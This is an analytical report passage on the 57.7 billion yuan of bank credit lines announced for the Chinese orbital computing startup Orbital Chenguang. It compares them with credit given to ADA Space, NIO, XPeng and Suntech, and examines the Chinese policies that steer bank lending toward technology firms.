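Banks could lend against Orbital Chenguang's future income more easily if a financially strong customer, such as a state telecom company, agreed to pay a minimum amount each year for several years. They could then base the loan on those payments rather than on more optimistic forecasts. Orbital Chenguang has not announced such a contract.

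## How earlier and similar credit lines to Chinese technology firms were used

Several Chinese technology companies have announced large credit lines, and some later published accounts showing how much they owed. These cases are the best available guide to how much Orbital Chenguang's twelve banks might lend.

### Strings of Space and its first tranche

The closest match is Strings of Space, a planned constellation of more than a thousand computing satellites. Hangzhou-based 地卫二 (Star.Vision) and 东方星链 (Dongfang Xinglian), from Shandong province, announced it at a trade fair in Hangzhou in September 2026. According to 胡, Star.Vision's 5 billion yuan credit line is from Agricultural Bank of China and Dongfang Xinglian's is from ICBC, each with a first portion of 500 million yuan.

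胡 describes financial support on this scale as rare in the industry, but the two credit lines together are less than a fifth of the total that Orbital Chenguang had announced five months earlier.

A stated first tranche suggests that the bank and the company have discussed an initial amount and its purpose. Outsiders can also look for the loan in the company's accounts. If the accounts for the next year or two show no new debt of around 500 million yuan, the bank has probably not lent the tranche in full.

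However, making a tranche available does not mean the borrower has drawn it. 胡 does not report a loan contract, payment date or conditions, or a timetable for the other 90 percent of each ceiling.

ADA Space's orders give a rough idea of what the money could buy. In the spring of 2026 the company had orders for 37 AI satellites worth 1.23 billion yuan, or about 33 million yuan each. At that price, the two first tranches and the minimum 20 percent from the owners would pay for about 37 satellites, and the full 10 billion yuan with matching capital would pay for about 375. Reaching the first thousand would cost over 20 billion yuan more, unless mass production lowered the price.

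The two companies plan to start small. Song Bingchen, a co-founder of Dongfang Xinglian, told Hu that they would first prove the technology on single satellites and then link several together. Over the next two or three years, they mainly want to add computing to Earth observation satellites. A first tranche of one tenth of the credit fits that plan.

Borrowing the same fraction would be far too much for Orbital Chenguang. A tenth of its credit lines is 5.77 billion yuan, and borrowing that would require the owners to put in about 1.44 billion yuan of project capital, roughly three times what the company appears to have raised from investors so far.

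The companies behind Strings of Space also have more business for a bank to examine. Star.Vision supplied Oman's first AI satellite, and Dongfang Xinglian has launched several satellites of its own. Between them, they work in more than 40 countries. They have also signed agreements for custom launches with the rocket companies Galactic Energy and Orienspace. These agreements should help a bank work out when the borrowers will need money.

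### How much ADA Space has borrowed

ADA Space's accounts show actual loans. The company applied to list its shares in Hong Kong in January 2025 and again in May 2026. The 2026 application, filed under its legal name, Adaspace Technology, describes the twelve computing satellites the company launched in May 2025.

| Million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 507.5 | 553.5 | 702.7 |
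| Net loss | 139.3 | 177.2 | 255.9 |
| Loans owed at year-end | 75.0 | 312.6 | 295.1 |
| Average interest rate on bank loans | 3.30% | 3.42% | 3.22% |

By the end of March 2026 the loans had risen to 362.5 million yuan, and ADA Space had another 516.1 million yuan in unused bank facilities. If all the loans came from such facilities, the company had drawn 41 percent of its total bank credit of about 879 million yuan.

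Orbital Chenguang's announced total is about 66 times the credit ADA Space has from all its banks. Its average line per bank is more than five times ADA Space's total.

ADA Space's figure for unused facilities and Orbital Chenguang's 57.7 billion yuan may not measure the same thing. A company applying for a listing has to describe its finances carefully, and ADA Space counts its unused facilities as part of the money available to it. It would therefore have good reason to leave out letters of intent and loose framework agreements. If Orbital Chenguang ever applied for a listing, it might report only a small fraction of the 57.7 billion yuan as unused bank facilities.

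ADA Space's early years are an even closer comparison. The company was founded in 2018 and launched its first AI satellite that December. In its January 2025 application, it reported revenue of 177 million yuan for 2022. Its later cash flows imply that it owed banks only about 40 million yuan at the end of that year, after more than four years in business.

Orbital Chenguang is two years old and has one satellite in orbit. If its banks were equally cautious, they would start with loans in the tens of millions of yuan.

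### On what terms ADA Space's banks lent

Almost all of the loans Chinese banks have made to ADA Space, a loss-making space company, are unsecured. The exception was a 10 million yuan loan in 2023, for which the company pledged patents. Its directors say the outstanding debt carries no important covenants (promises such as keeping debt below a certain level).

ADA Space's loans are small, though, and more than half of its debt at the end of 2025 was due within a year. The rest appears to be mainly one long-term loan, which the company repays at about 27 million yuan a year. That loan first appears in the accounts for 2024, when ADA Space finished paying for its headquarters in Chengdu, so it may have funded offices rather than satellites.

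The low interest rate helps explain the small amounts, because a bank lending at 3.22 percent can afford very few defaults. These banks seem to have controlled their risk by limiting how much they lent.

The banks also asked for cash deposits when they guaranteed ADA Space's payments to suppliers. At the end of 2023 and 2024, these deposits equaled almost 90 percent of the company's outstanding bills. By the end of 2025, they equaled only 46 percent of the bills, which had grown about sixfold in a year to 99 million yuan. The banks had apparently come to trust the company more.

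Some of Orbital Chenguang's credit could be for bills of this kind. If its banks also required a 46 percent deposit, a 100 million yuan facility would tie up 46 million yuan of the company's cash and provide 54 million yuan of net credit.

### Who paid for ADA Space's satellites

ADA Space has raised much more money from investors than from banks. From 2023 to 2025 it took out about 497 million yuan of new bank loans, while investors put about 1.5 billion yuan into the company and its subsidiaries. In 2025 it repaid slightly more bank debt than it borrowed. In April 2026 it completed a share sale of 3.55 billion yuan, almost ten times its bank loans at the time. It plans to use part of the proceeds of its Hong Kong listing to repay banks.

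ADA Space's customers also cover much of its costs, because it builds satellites mainly to sell them. It listed no satellites among its fixed assets at the end of 2025, although it had launched the twelve-satellite constellation that May. By March 2026, customers had paid it 221 million yuan for products and services they had not yet received.

A company that sells a satellite for 33 million yuan may need bank loans only for the months before the customer pays. If Orbital Chenguang kept its satellites and rented out their computing power, it would have to finance them for years. It could therefore need far more debt than ADA Space, and banks could be less certain of being repaid.

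ADA Space has earned little even from selling its computing satellites. They brought in 225 million yuan of revenue in 2025, but only 17 million was left after direct costs. One project's contract price had fallen below its cost. At the average interest rate, a year's interest on the company's loans would equal more than half of that 17 million.

Having government customers may not make a company safe to lend to, because they can be slow to pay. ADA Space's accounts show that state-owned companies and projects led by them owed it 588 million yuan at the end of 2025, three quarters of the total its customers owed. They had paid only 16 percent of this when the company prepared its application the following spring. On average, ADA Space waits more than a year to be paid, which it blames largely on its state customers' budgeting and approval procedures.

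ADA Space has set aside 157 million yuan for customer debts it may never collect, a fifth of what customers owe it. The company says state customers normally have good credit, but loan payments due every six months are hard to make on time when customers pay after a year. Orbital Chenguang would need spare cash or a more flexible repayment schedule, even if every customer eventually paid.

Launch failure is a further risk. In January 2026 ADA Space lost two experimental satellites, which had cost 8.4 million yuan, when a new rocket failed on its first flight. ADA Space says insurance is generally unavailable for first flights, and it did not expect compensation from the launch company. A bank that wanted insured satellites as security would therefore have to rule out first flights, including those of reusable rockets that might later lower costs.

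A lender would also want proof of government approval. China's national planning agency must approve satellite projects, and in February 2025 it approved 60 more satellites for ADA Space. The company must start producing them within two years and finish within another 30 months. Five of ADA Space's earlier satellites had gone ahead without this approval. Banks might therefore release money for a large constellation only as each batch of satellites is approved.

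### What banks seem to want from a space company

Chinese banks are now seeking to lend to many space companies, including ADA Space. *Chinese Lenders Chase Commercial-Space Boom* (2026), an English report by Caixin, said in July that commercial lenders were increasing credit support for the sector. Two days earlier, 范 wrote in a Chinese-language Caixin article that commercial space was one of the main areas in which large and medium-sized banks were expanding technology lending.

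范 also asked whether banks dare to give credit to young companies, and at what stage. ADA Space's record suggests that they do, but that the large sums come later. Its bank debt grew about sevenfold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, while its annual revenue quadrupled.

Industrial Bank's loans to Lanyue and Yinglong fit this pattern because the bank could rely on Lanyue's growing orders and Yinglong's launch schedule.

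These examples probably make the banks look bolder than they are, because banks and borrowers have little reason to publicize rejected applications. The examples still suggest that credit usually grows with a company's business, but Orbital Chenguang announced its 57.7 billion yuan in credit lines three months before its first satellite reached orbit. The banks either departed far from their usual practice or expected to check the business later, when the company asked for an actual loan.

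### The car makers NIO and XPeng

In July 2020, the main Chinese business of the electric car maker NIO signed strategic cooperation agreements with six banks for 10.4 billion yuan of credit. XPeng, another electric car maker, announced 12.8 billion yuan of credit from five banks in January 2021. The five included Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China and CITIC Bank, which are now among Orbital Chenguang's twelve banks.

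Both companies are listed in New York and file annual accounts with the American securities regulator. These accounts give each company's total debt, which is the most it could have owed under the announced lines at the end of each year. They may not show loans taken out and repaid between those dates.

NIO had about 1.55 billion yuan of short-term loans at the end of 2020, almost six months after the announcement, up from 0.9 billion a year earlier. Even if all of these loans came from the six banks, they accounted for only 15 percent of the announced credit. By the end of 2021, NIO's short-term loans had reached 5.23 billion yuan, equal to half of the announced amount.

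XPeng borrowed even more slowly. It owed lenders about 1.8 billion yuan just before it announced the credit lines and slightly less at the end of 2021. During 2022 its debt rose to about 7.8 billion. The increase of 6 billion over two years equals 47 percent of the announced credit, although other lenders may have provided some of it.

These figures leave out bank acceptances, which car makers use heavily to pay suppliers. Acceptances count against a company's credit ceiling, so both companies may have used more of their credit than their loans suggest.

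Neither company was short of cash, and both kept the credit lines mainly as a reserve, so the slow start does not mean that the banks refused to lend. NIO raised about $5 billion by selling shares in 2020, on top of 7 billion yuan promised by investors led by the city of Hefei. XPeng raised more than $4 billion in New York in the second half of the same year.

Orbital Chenguang announced its credit lines only eight months ago, and XPeng's debt had not grown even a year after it announced its own. The lack of a known drawdown is therefore weak evidence that Orbital Chenguang's credit lines will never be used.

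However, the car makers were growing quickly when they borrowed. NIO delivered more than 43,000 cars in 2020, about twice as many as the year before, and XPeng's revenue more than tripled in 2021. They needed money to buy more parts and build more factory space, and banks know how to lend for both. Waiting won't improve Orbital Chenguang's chances until it creates that kind of demand.

### China Development Bank and the solar companies

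The most worrying precedent is from the solar industry. In 2010 China Development Bank, a state bank that lends in support of government policy, signed agreements with five makers of solar panels and their components for credit of up to 206 billion yuan in total, about $30 billion at the time.

| Company | Ceiling | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| LDK Solar | 60 billion yuan | Missed bond payments in 2013; provisional liquidators took over the parent company in 2014 |
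| Suntech | 50 billion yuan | Defaulted on $541 million of bonds in March 2013 |
| Yingli | 36 billion yuan | Failed to repay a domestic bond in full in 2015 |
| Trina Solar | 30 billion yuan | Survived; later moved its listing to Shanghai |
| JA Solar | 30 billion yuan | Survived; later moved its listing to Shenzhen |

LDK's credit ceiling was almost the same as Orbital Chenguang's $8.4 billion total. The solar agreements, like today's strategic credit agreements, were frameworks that left individual loans to later contracts.

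The five companies' total drawdowns are not known, but Suntech's failure gives some idea of the scale. Its main subsidiary owed nine Chinese banks 7.1 billion yuan when it entered bankruptcy proceedings in March 2013. Even if all of that was lent under the agreement, it was 14 percent of the 50 billion yuan ceiling. Other parts of the group also had debts, and Suntech had repaid some earlier loans, so the share it used over the whole period could have been higher.

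Less than three years after announcing the agreement, Suntech could not find the cash to repay $541 million of bonds, an amount equal to about 7 percent of the agreement's credit limit. A borrower can learn little from the limit on a framework agreement about what the bank will do in a crisis, when a new loan application is most likely to fail.

Suntech, once the world's largest maker of solar panels, was hurt by oversupply rather than by its technology. Chinese companies had built so many factories that panel prices fell by more than half in about two years. Easy credit contributed to this, since the same bank was backing several competitors at once. Orbital computing could also develop an oversupply, because Orbital Chenguang, ADA Space, Strings of Space and others are all planning large constellations for a market that barely exists.

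Suntech's lenders lost heavily. Under the plan to restructure its main subsidiary, ordinary creditors received less than a third of what they were owed. They recovered that much because another solar company wanted the factories and was willing to pay 3 billion yuan. A failed satellite operator would have less to sell, and its satellites would keep aging in orbit while creditors looked for a buyer.

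Another of China Development Bank's solar loans shows the risk of relying on a guarantor. In 2010 the bank lent 554 million euros for solar plants in Italy, and Suntech guaranteed the loan. Suntech believed it was protected because its business partner had pledged 560 million euros of German government bonds. In 2012 Suntech announced that the bonds might never have existed. If anyone guarantees Orbital Chenguang's debt, the banks will need to check what the guarantor owns and what else it has guaranteed.

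### Comparing the cases

The table compares the announced credit limits with later borrowing. For NIO, XPeng and Suntech, the borrowing may include money from banks outside the announced agreements.

| Borrower | Credit ceiling | Basis | Later borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital Chenguang | 57.7 billion yuan | Strategic credit agreements and letters of intent | None known after eight months |
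| Strings of Space | 10 billion | Two strategic credit agreements, with first tranches of 1 billion in total | None reported |
| ADA Space | About 0.88 billion | Bank facilities, used and unused | 0.36 billion owed in March 2026 |
| NIO | 10.4 billion | Strategic cooperation agreements | 1.55 billion of short-term loans after six months; 5.23 billion after 18 months |
| XPeng | 12.8 billion | Strategic cooperation agreements | No increase after one year; increase of 6 billion after two |
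| Suntech | 50 billion | Framework agreement with one state bank | Main subsidiary owed banks 7.1 billion after three years |

The average of these percentages would be a poor estimate of how much Orbital Chenguang will borrow. ADA Space was using 41 percent of its credit, for example, and the same share for Orbital Chenguang would be a loan of almost 24 billion yuan, which is implausibly large for a company with no announced customers. ADA Space's percentage is high partly because its credit ceiling is low and its banks had probably approved most of the credit.

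The companies differed most in revenue. NIO's credit lines equaled about 1.3 times its previous year's revenue, and XPeng's about 2.2 times. For the solar companies, the ratio was roughly four to eight, and three of the five defaulted. Five companies are too few to prove that the size of the credit lines mattered. To match even the highest of these ratios, a company with 57.7 billion yuan of credit would need annual revenue of about 7 billion yuan, ten times ADA Space's 2025 revenue.

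The companies' assets differ almost as much. The car and solar companies had land, buildings, machines and stocks of finished goods, all of which a bank can inspect and sell. ADA Space owns a headquarters building worth about 370 million yuan, slightly more than its total bank debt, and has not mortgaged the building. Orbital Chenguang's best-known asset is a 400 kg satellite in orbit at an altitude of several hundred kilometers.

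A stock market listing also changes how a company uses bank credit. NIO and XPeng could sell shares quickly when investors were enthusiastic, so they could grow without using their credit lines. This also reassured their banks, because the proceeds could repay a loan if car sales were disappointing. Orbital Chenguang is unlisted and has to negotiate each share sale privately, and its largest known sale raised 170 million yuan. If it leaves most of its credit unused, that is more likely because it cannot yet meet the banks' conditions than because it can raise the money from shareholders.

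## Government policies that direct bank credit and state capital to technology firms

Government policy may be one reason the twelve banks offered Orbital Chenguang far more credit than its business can support today. Chinese officials can encourage technology lending by judging banks partly on it, supplying low-interest funding for it and paying some of the borrower's interest, so they rarely need to order a bank to make a particular loan.

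According to the People's Bank of China, the central bank, ministries choose which fields to support. Banks pick the borrowers, manage the loans and then apply to the central bank for cheap funding. Officials later check a sample of the loans, and a bank that has lent outside the chosen fields must make up the shortfall or lose the funding.

### How officials judge banks on technology lending

At the Central Financial Work Conference in October 2023, which set the direction of financial policy, China's leaders named five priorities for finance: technology first, then green projects, small borrowers, pensions and the digital economy. The central government stopped controlling the total amount of lending in the late 1990s, so officials mostly pursue such priorities through appraisals and incentives.

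China's central bank regularly scores banks in a review known as the macroprudential assessment. According to its monetary policy report for the second quarter of 2026, officials have been adjusting the assessment to encourage more support for technology and smaller firms. Regulators have also told banks to accept a higher rate of bad loans from technology firms than from other borrowers, and to excuse loan officers for failed loans if they followed procedures. At an official press conference translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the government encouraged banks to open specialized technology branches and improve how they assess those branches.

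Without such pressure, banks tend to favor firms with collateral and steady cash flow over technology startups, as banking scholar Guo noted in MNI's *PBOC To Boost Tech Loans Via Structural Tools*.

Technology loans were up 12.0 percent on the year in September 2026, according to 中国人民银行's *2026年第三季度中国货币政策执行报告* (2026), while total bank lending in yuan grew only 5.2 percent in the year to June. These figures count money that banks have lent, so a letter of intent to Orbital Chenguang does not increase them, but it could help a branch manager show head office that the branch is pursuing technology clients.

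Ministries also give banks lists of suitable companies and projects. By mid-November 2024, banks had signed loan contracts worth nearly 400 billion yuan with 1,737 of these companies and projects, according to 新华社's *近4000亿元!科技创新和技术改造贷款加速落地* (2024). Officials wanted banks to discuss financing with every one listed, but left the lending decisions to the banks. This gives banks a reason to write letters of intent even when they doubt they will lend. Orbital Chenguang has not said whether it is on such a list.

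### What relending is worth to a bank

The cheap funding is called relending, because the central bank lends to a commercial bank that has already lent to a favored borrower. The central bank started its current program for technology in April 2024 with a quota of 500 billion yuan, which it has since raised several times. The latest increase, in September 2026, took the quota from 1.2 to 1.4 trillion yuan (沈, 2026, *中国人民银行调整完善若干货币政策工具，增加科技创新和技术改造再贷款额度2000亿元*).

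The same decision raised the share of each loan that the central bank will fund from 60 percent to 100 percent. The one-year rate on this funding has been 1.25 percent since January 19, 2026, when the central bank cut it from 1.5 percent, according to CGTN (2026).

Suppose a bank lends 10 million yuan for a year to a young technology company at 2.7 percent, about the average rate on loans under the program in April 2026. The bank then borrows the full 10 million from the central bank.

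| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Interest the company owes the bank | 270,000 yuan |
| Interest the bank owes the central bank | 125,000 yuan |
| What the bank keeps, before staff and other costs | 145,000 yuan |
| What the bank still owes the central bank if the company repays nothing | 10.125 million yuan |

The bank bears the whole loss if a borrower defaults, because the central bank funds 100 percent of the loan but does not guarantee it. To make up for one complete default, the bank would need a year's margin from about 70 sound loans of the same size. Global Times reported that, when the program began, the central bank said banks would make their own decisions and bear the risk.

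Central bank relending also saves banks little compared with the risk of lending to a company with no profit. The relending rate is 1.25 percent, slightly more than the average of 1.20 percent that Chinese banks paid on new one-year deposits in June 2026. Collecting deposits has other costs, such as running branches, and the central bank says relending is cheaper than borrowing in wholesale markets.

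The program's record suggests that it suits loans much smaller than Orbital Chenguang's credit lines. By the end of April 2026, banks had made 218.8 billion yuan of technology innovation loans under it, and 21,000 smaller technology firms had received their first loans, according to Zhitongcaijing (2026). Even if all of that money had gone to those firms, they would have received an average of about 10 million yuan each. A further 1.3 trillion yuan went to 8,250 equipment projects, or about 158 million yuan per project. Orbital Chenguang's average credit line is 4.8 billion yuan, about thirty times the average for those projects.

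A first loan to Orbital Chenguang could suit the program, since officials want it to reach young firms that have never borrowed. But the company may be too large for the category of small and medium-sized technology firms. A 2017 national standard limits those firms to 200 million yuan in assets, and Orbital Chenguang has raised about 465 million yuan from investors. Officials opened another route in 2026 by extending the program to private small and medium-sized firms that spend heavily on research, according to Jiemian's *China expands tech upgrade relending program to 1.2 trillion yuan*. They also added artificial intelligence to the fields in which equipment projects qualify.

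The funding is also too short for longer loans. *Relending Facility to Spur Sci-tech Innovation* (Li, 2024) reports that under the 2024 terms, a bank could renew the one-year funding twice, for three years in all. A bank that made a five-year satellite loan would have to find other money for the last two years.

Two city banks among the twelve, Bank of Beijing and Bank of Hangzhou, could not use the program at the start. The People's Bank of China's *Introduction to Structural Monetary Policy Instruments* limits it to 21 nationwide institutions, including the large state banks and the national joint-stock banks. The other ten banks are among the 21. City banks have a separate relending program for small and medium-sized private firms, also at 1.25 percent, but Orbital Chenguang might not count as private because the institute's legal status is unclear.

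All this support is small compared with ordinary bank lending. China's technology loans totaled 44.1 trillion yuan in mid-2025, according to MNI, and the entire relending quota equals about 3 percent of that.

### Interest subsidies and shared losses

The Ministry of Finance subsidizes interest on loans that small and medium-sized private firms take out from January 2026 onward for fixed assets. Under its notice *关于实施中小微企业贷款贴息政策的通知* (2026), the government pays 1.5 percentage points of the interest for up to two years, on up to 50 million yuan of loans per firm.

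If the 10 million yuan loan in the example qualified, the company would pay 120,000 yuan of the year's interest and the government would pay the other 150,000. The bank would still receive 270,000 yuan, and it would lose the same amount as before if the company defaulted.

The notice's list of favored industries includes servers, large passenger aircraft and emerging fields such as AI, but not satellites. A bank could argue that an orbital data center belongs under servers or AI. But a company can receive at most 1.5 million yuan in subsidies over two years, less than a thousandth of one year's interest on Orbital Chenguang's full credit total. That could help the company with a first loan, but it is too small to explain credit offers worth billions.

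Another program does reduce investors' losses, but only on bonds, so it doesn't protect banks that make ordinary loans. In May 2025 the central bank's governor, Pan Gongsheng, announced a risk-sharing tool for bonds that fund technology, according to 环球网. The central bank provides low-cost funds to buy these bonds and works with local governments and guarantee companies, which can absorb part of the loss if an issuer defaults.

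China has a network of government-backed companies that guarantee loans. Under a 2024 program for smaller technology firms, they can take on up to 80 percent of a loan's risk, leaving the bank with the rest. Such a guarantee would affect a bank's decision to lend much more than relending does, but Orbital Chenguang has not announced one.

The state can also help owners raise the project capital that a large loan requires. State policy banks, which carry out government aims, put capital into major projects through "new policy-based financial instruments." The second-quarter monetary policy report lists AI and the digital economy among the priorities for this money. Such an investment in Orbital Chenguang would be one of the few realistic ways to make a very large loan possible, and it would show that officials had picked this particular project.

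### Letting banks buy shares

Chinese commercial banks generally cannot buy company shares directly, but they can buy them through subsidiaries called bank investment companies. The five largest state banks set up the first of these in 2017, mainly to turn the debts of struggling companies into shares.

Regulators later let bank investment companies buy shares in healthy companies, starting with a trial in Shanghai in 2020. In September 2024 they expanded the trial to 18 cities, including Beijing, and raised the limits. A bank investment company may now use its own money to put up to 10 percent of its total assets into such shares, up from 4 percent, and may provide up to 30 percent of a single private equity fund, up from 20 percent.

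In 2025 regulators extended the trial to the provinces around those cities and allowed more banks to set up investment companies. China Merchants Bank, CITIC Bank and Industrial Bank have since set them up, joining Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of Communications. Half of Orbital Chenguang's twelve banks therefore have a subsidiary that could in principle buy shares in the company. So far only funds linked to two other banks, ICBC and China Construction Bank, are known to have bought any.

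### Which policies mention computing in space

Most of these measures apply to technology firms in general. Space policies are closer to Orbital Chenguang's business, but few of them deal with orbital data centers. The table lists the general measures and the space policies separately.

| Policy or plan | What it supports | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| Relending and interest subsidies | Smaller technology firms, new equipment, AI | General technology |
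| Party proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, October 2025 | Aerospace as an emerging industry; a national computing network | General technology and space |
| National action plan for commercial space, November 2025 | Commercial space companies, through measures such as a national investment fund | Commercial space as a whole |
| CASC's five-year plan, reported in January 2026 | Gigawatt-scale computing facilities in orbit | Space computing |
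| Beijing's priorities for 2026–2030 | Space data centers | Space computing |

The Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) call for China to become a strong space power and to build a nationwide computing network, as separate goals. A bank could cite both to support a loan to Orbital Chenguang or to hundreds of other companies.

The China National Space Administration's action plan for commercial space, which runs to 2027, calls for a national fund for the sector and encourages local governments and financial institutions to invest. An investment from that fund would be much stronger evidence of official support for a company than the plan is.

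The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) is the main state-owned maker of China's rockets and satellites. In January 2026, state television reported that CASC intended to build gigawatt-scale computing infrastructure in space under its own five-year plan. The plan depends on much better technology, because launch alone currently costs about 2.7 trillion yuan per gigawatt. It also doesn't directly help Orbital Chenguang. CASC could become the company's supplier, but it could also become a competitor that banks would consider far safer to lend to.

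Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the central bank gave policy banks cheaper money for six kinds of network: water systems, power grids, computing power, communications, urban pipelines and logistics. It is unclear whether satellites would count as part of a computing network. The measure came five months after Orbital Chenguang's announcement, and none of the twelve lenders is a policy bank.

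The city of Beijing has offered the most specific support. Guo Lantao, a deputy head of the city's science and technology commission, said in November 2026 that the city had made space data centers a priority in its plans for an international innovation center, as 张 reported. Guo wants Beijing to link reusable rockets, computing satellites and AI services in one local industry. Guo also called space data centers national infrastructure, but this was a city official's description and came with no national funding.

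The institute that controls Orbital Chenguang has received some help under this policy. In July 2026 Beijing approved a key laboratory for computing in space, which has begun offering research grants to members of the institute's consortium.

But the city is also backing other groups. In June 2026 it opened a Space Computing Innovation Center in Haidian, its main technology district, along with an alliance of 108 prospective members, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026). The center plans to develop chips, satellite platforms and cloud software for use in orbit. Lenders cannot tell from Beijing's priorities which of these groups, if any, the city would rescue.

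Other cities are doing the same. Shanghai announced two computing constellations in 2026, one in July and one in September. ADA Space in Chengdu plans 2,800 satellites. Zhu Keli, who heads a Chinese economic research institute, said in Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) that spreading projects across regions avoids duplication because each region builds on its own strengths. That seems doubtful, since several groups want a thousand satellites or more and would seek many of the same customers.

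### State money in shares of two competitors

Governments that want a space project to go ahead often buy shares in it. Two other companies show how much money this can involve.

Shanghai Yuanxin Satellite Technology operates Qianfan, a constellation meant to provide internet access from thousands of satellites. In June 2026 it published a plan on Shanghai's equity exchange to raise between 5 billion and 15 billion yuan from no more than three new investors, according to China Money Network's *Yuanxin Satellite Initiates New Round of Large Financing* (2026). Existing shareholders would keep at least 80 percent of the company, and the state would keep control. The article calls the round completed, but the details it gives are those of an offer.

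If the new investors paid 5 billion yuan for at most 20 percent, Yuanxin would be worth at least 25 billion yuan. Orbital Chenguang was worth about 1.26 billion yuan in June, if its last investors paid the April price. Yuanxin plans to use the new investment to build satellites, do research, find customers and fund daily operations.

Zhongke Xingyun's business is closer to Orbital Chenguang's. It started in Hefei in November 2026 to build a computing network in space, using technology from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It has registered capital of 1.5 billion yuan and sixteen founding shareholders, according to *注册资本达15亿元，谁在切入“太空算力网”建设？* (冀, 2026). Five of the shareholders are listed companies, including the chip designer Hygon and the server maker Sugon.

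Three investment vehicles linked to the city of Hefei hold 16, 13.33 and 13.33 percent of the company. If the founders bought their shares at face value, as is usual for a new company, these stakes cost about 640 million yuan in total. That is more than Orbital Chenguang appears to have raised from all its investors. A company owned by the central government and funds tied to Anhui, Hefei's province, also invested.

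Chinese law gives shareholders up to five years to pay for the capital they have subscribed, so Zhongke Xingyun may not have all of this money yet. Once it does, 1.5 billion yuan could provide the 20 percent project capital needed for up to 6 billion yuan of loans. Orbital Chenguang's share sales could support at most 1.86 billion yuan of loans.

Some of the founders have warned their own shareholders that the main technology had not gone through large-scale engineering tests in orbit, the business model was unproven and the project might struggle to raise money. Hefei nevertheless accepted these risks as a shareholder. Beijing has done the same for Orbital Chenguang on a much smaller scale, through city and district funds that probably invested about 30 million yuan in May. Buying more shares would be an obvious way for the city to show that it considered the company essential.

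### Political direction or competition for a client

The twelve banks may have made their offers because officials asked them to support Orbital Chenguang, or because they were competing for a well-connected client.

Twelve banks backed Orbital Chenguang before it had launched a satellite, which is unusual and suggests political direction. The company's business also fits both national goals and Beijing's plans. Business results alone would not explain why it received about 66 times as much credit as ADA Space, even if the two totals count different things.

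The list of banks, however, suggests that the central government did not order them to finance orbital data centers. It omits ICBC, China Construction Bank and Postal Savings Bank, three of the country's six large state banks, as well as China Development Bank, which the government has often used for big strategic projects. A central order would probably have included at least some of them. Bank of Hangzhou, which is on the list, has a long record of lending to technology startups and a branch in Beijing, so it had commercial reasons to take part.

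Banks also badly need new borrowers. Total bank loans grew by 6.2 percent in 2025, more slowly than in previous years, according to *Growth of China's credit stock slowed last year* (2026) by BOFIT, a research institute at Finland's central bank. Growth slowed further in the first half of 2026, when banks' new yuan lending to businesses, households and other nonfinancial borrowers was almost 2 trillion yuan lower than a year earlier and household debt was shrinking.

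Loan rates reflect the same pressure. In June 2026 banks made 51 percent of their loans at rates below the benchmark, compared with 16 percent in August 2019. A bank short of good borrowers has more reason to offer a letter of intent to a startup backed by city funds, a Lenovo fund and a research institute.

Competition explains the letters of intent better than a government order does, but it does not explain why a bank would actually lend 4.8 billion yuan to a company with no announced customers. Policy probably influenced the offers too, because banks know that officials want more technology lending and will favor a client that Beijing supports. Banks can respond to that pressure without being asked to make a particular loan.

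Several kinds of evidence, most of it in the banks' files, would help to separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | More likely if officials directed the offers | More likely if banks competed |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the agreements and letters | Close together, soon after an official meeting | Spread over months |
| Official documents | A list or request that names the company | None, or only general guidance on technology |
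| Terms | Similar wording and amounts at every bank | Different amounts, fees and conditions |
| Internal reviews | Approval despite objections from credit staff | Normal review, or no review yet |
| Public support | A guarantee or subsidy arranged for this company | Only programs open to any similar firm |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. Twelve similar letters could mean only that the company sent every bank the same draft, and agreements signed close together could mean that it wanted to announce them with its April share sale. A written request that named the company would be stronger evidence.

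If a bank lent Orbital Chenguang several hundred million yuan at about 3 percent, without a guarantee or a customer contract, the interest would not cover the risk, and political pressure would become the more likely explanation for the loan. A loan of 20 million yuan at the same rate would resemble those Chinese banks already make to many young technology firms.

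## What economic studies find about state finance for Chinese firms

Even if policy shaped the twelve banks' offers, the money could still be well spent. Economists have tested how well state finance works in China by studying bank loans, government subsidies and share purchases by state funds. None of the studies below covers credit that a company has been offered but has not used.

In all this research, it is hard to separate the effect of state money from the effect of how officials choose which companies receive it. Suppose companies with state money grow by 20 percent a year and other companies by 10 percent. The money may have helped, or officials may have picked companies that were going to grow quickly anyway. If officials instead mostly rescue weak companies, state money will look harmful even when it helps.

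### Who received bank loans in the 2009 stimulus

At the end of 2008, China responded to the global financial crisis with 4 trillion yuan of extra government spending and looser rules for bank lending. New bank loans doubled. *Credit Allocation Under Economic Stimulus* (Cong, Gao and colleagues, 2019) examines who received them by matching confidential records from the 19 largest banks, which covered 80 percent of bank lending to firms, with a government survey of manufacturers.

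A firm that borrows more may simply have better prospects, so Cong and colleagues looked for extra credit that had nothing to do with the firm itself. If two similar toolmakers in the same city have always used different banks, and one bank expanded its lending faster in 2009, that expansion is the likely reason its customer then borrowed more than the other toolmaker. The researchers measured each bank's expansion by its loans to firms in other cities and industries, so that a local boom in toolmaking would not distort the results.

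The extra credit created jobs. A firm whose credit grew 1 percent more than another's increased its workforce by 0.3 percent more. But much of the credit went to weaker firms. Until 2008, when banks lent more, the firms with the highest returns on capital gained the most. This reversed in 2009 and 2010, when the same increase in a bank's lending raised borrowing 38 percent more at state-owned firms than at private ones, and less productive private firms gained more than more productive ones.

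The state's stake in a bank mattered less. State-owned banks had close ties to state-owned firms, but banks with a larger state stake did not expand their lending faster. This is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the state links of Orbital Chenguang's twelve banks.

Manufacturing received only 23 percent of new bank loans in 2008, according to *Impacts of Monetary Stimulus on Credit Allocation and the Macroeconomy*. In *Monetary Stimulus Amidst the Infrastructure Investment Spree*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2020) used loans to all sectors and also found that private firms were at a disadvantage, because infrastructure spending weakened the flow of new credit to them. In *Policy Distorion in Credit Allocation*, Ho, Li and colleagues found that after the stimulus announcement, one large state-owned bank cut interest rates significantly more for state-owned firms than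 for comparable private ones.

### Whether subsidies made companies more productive

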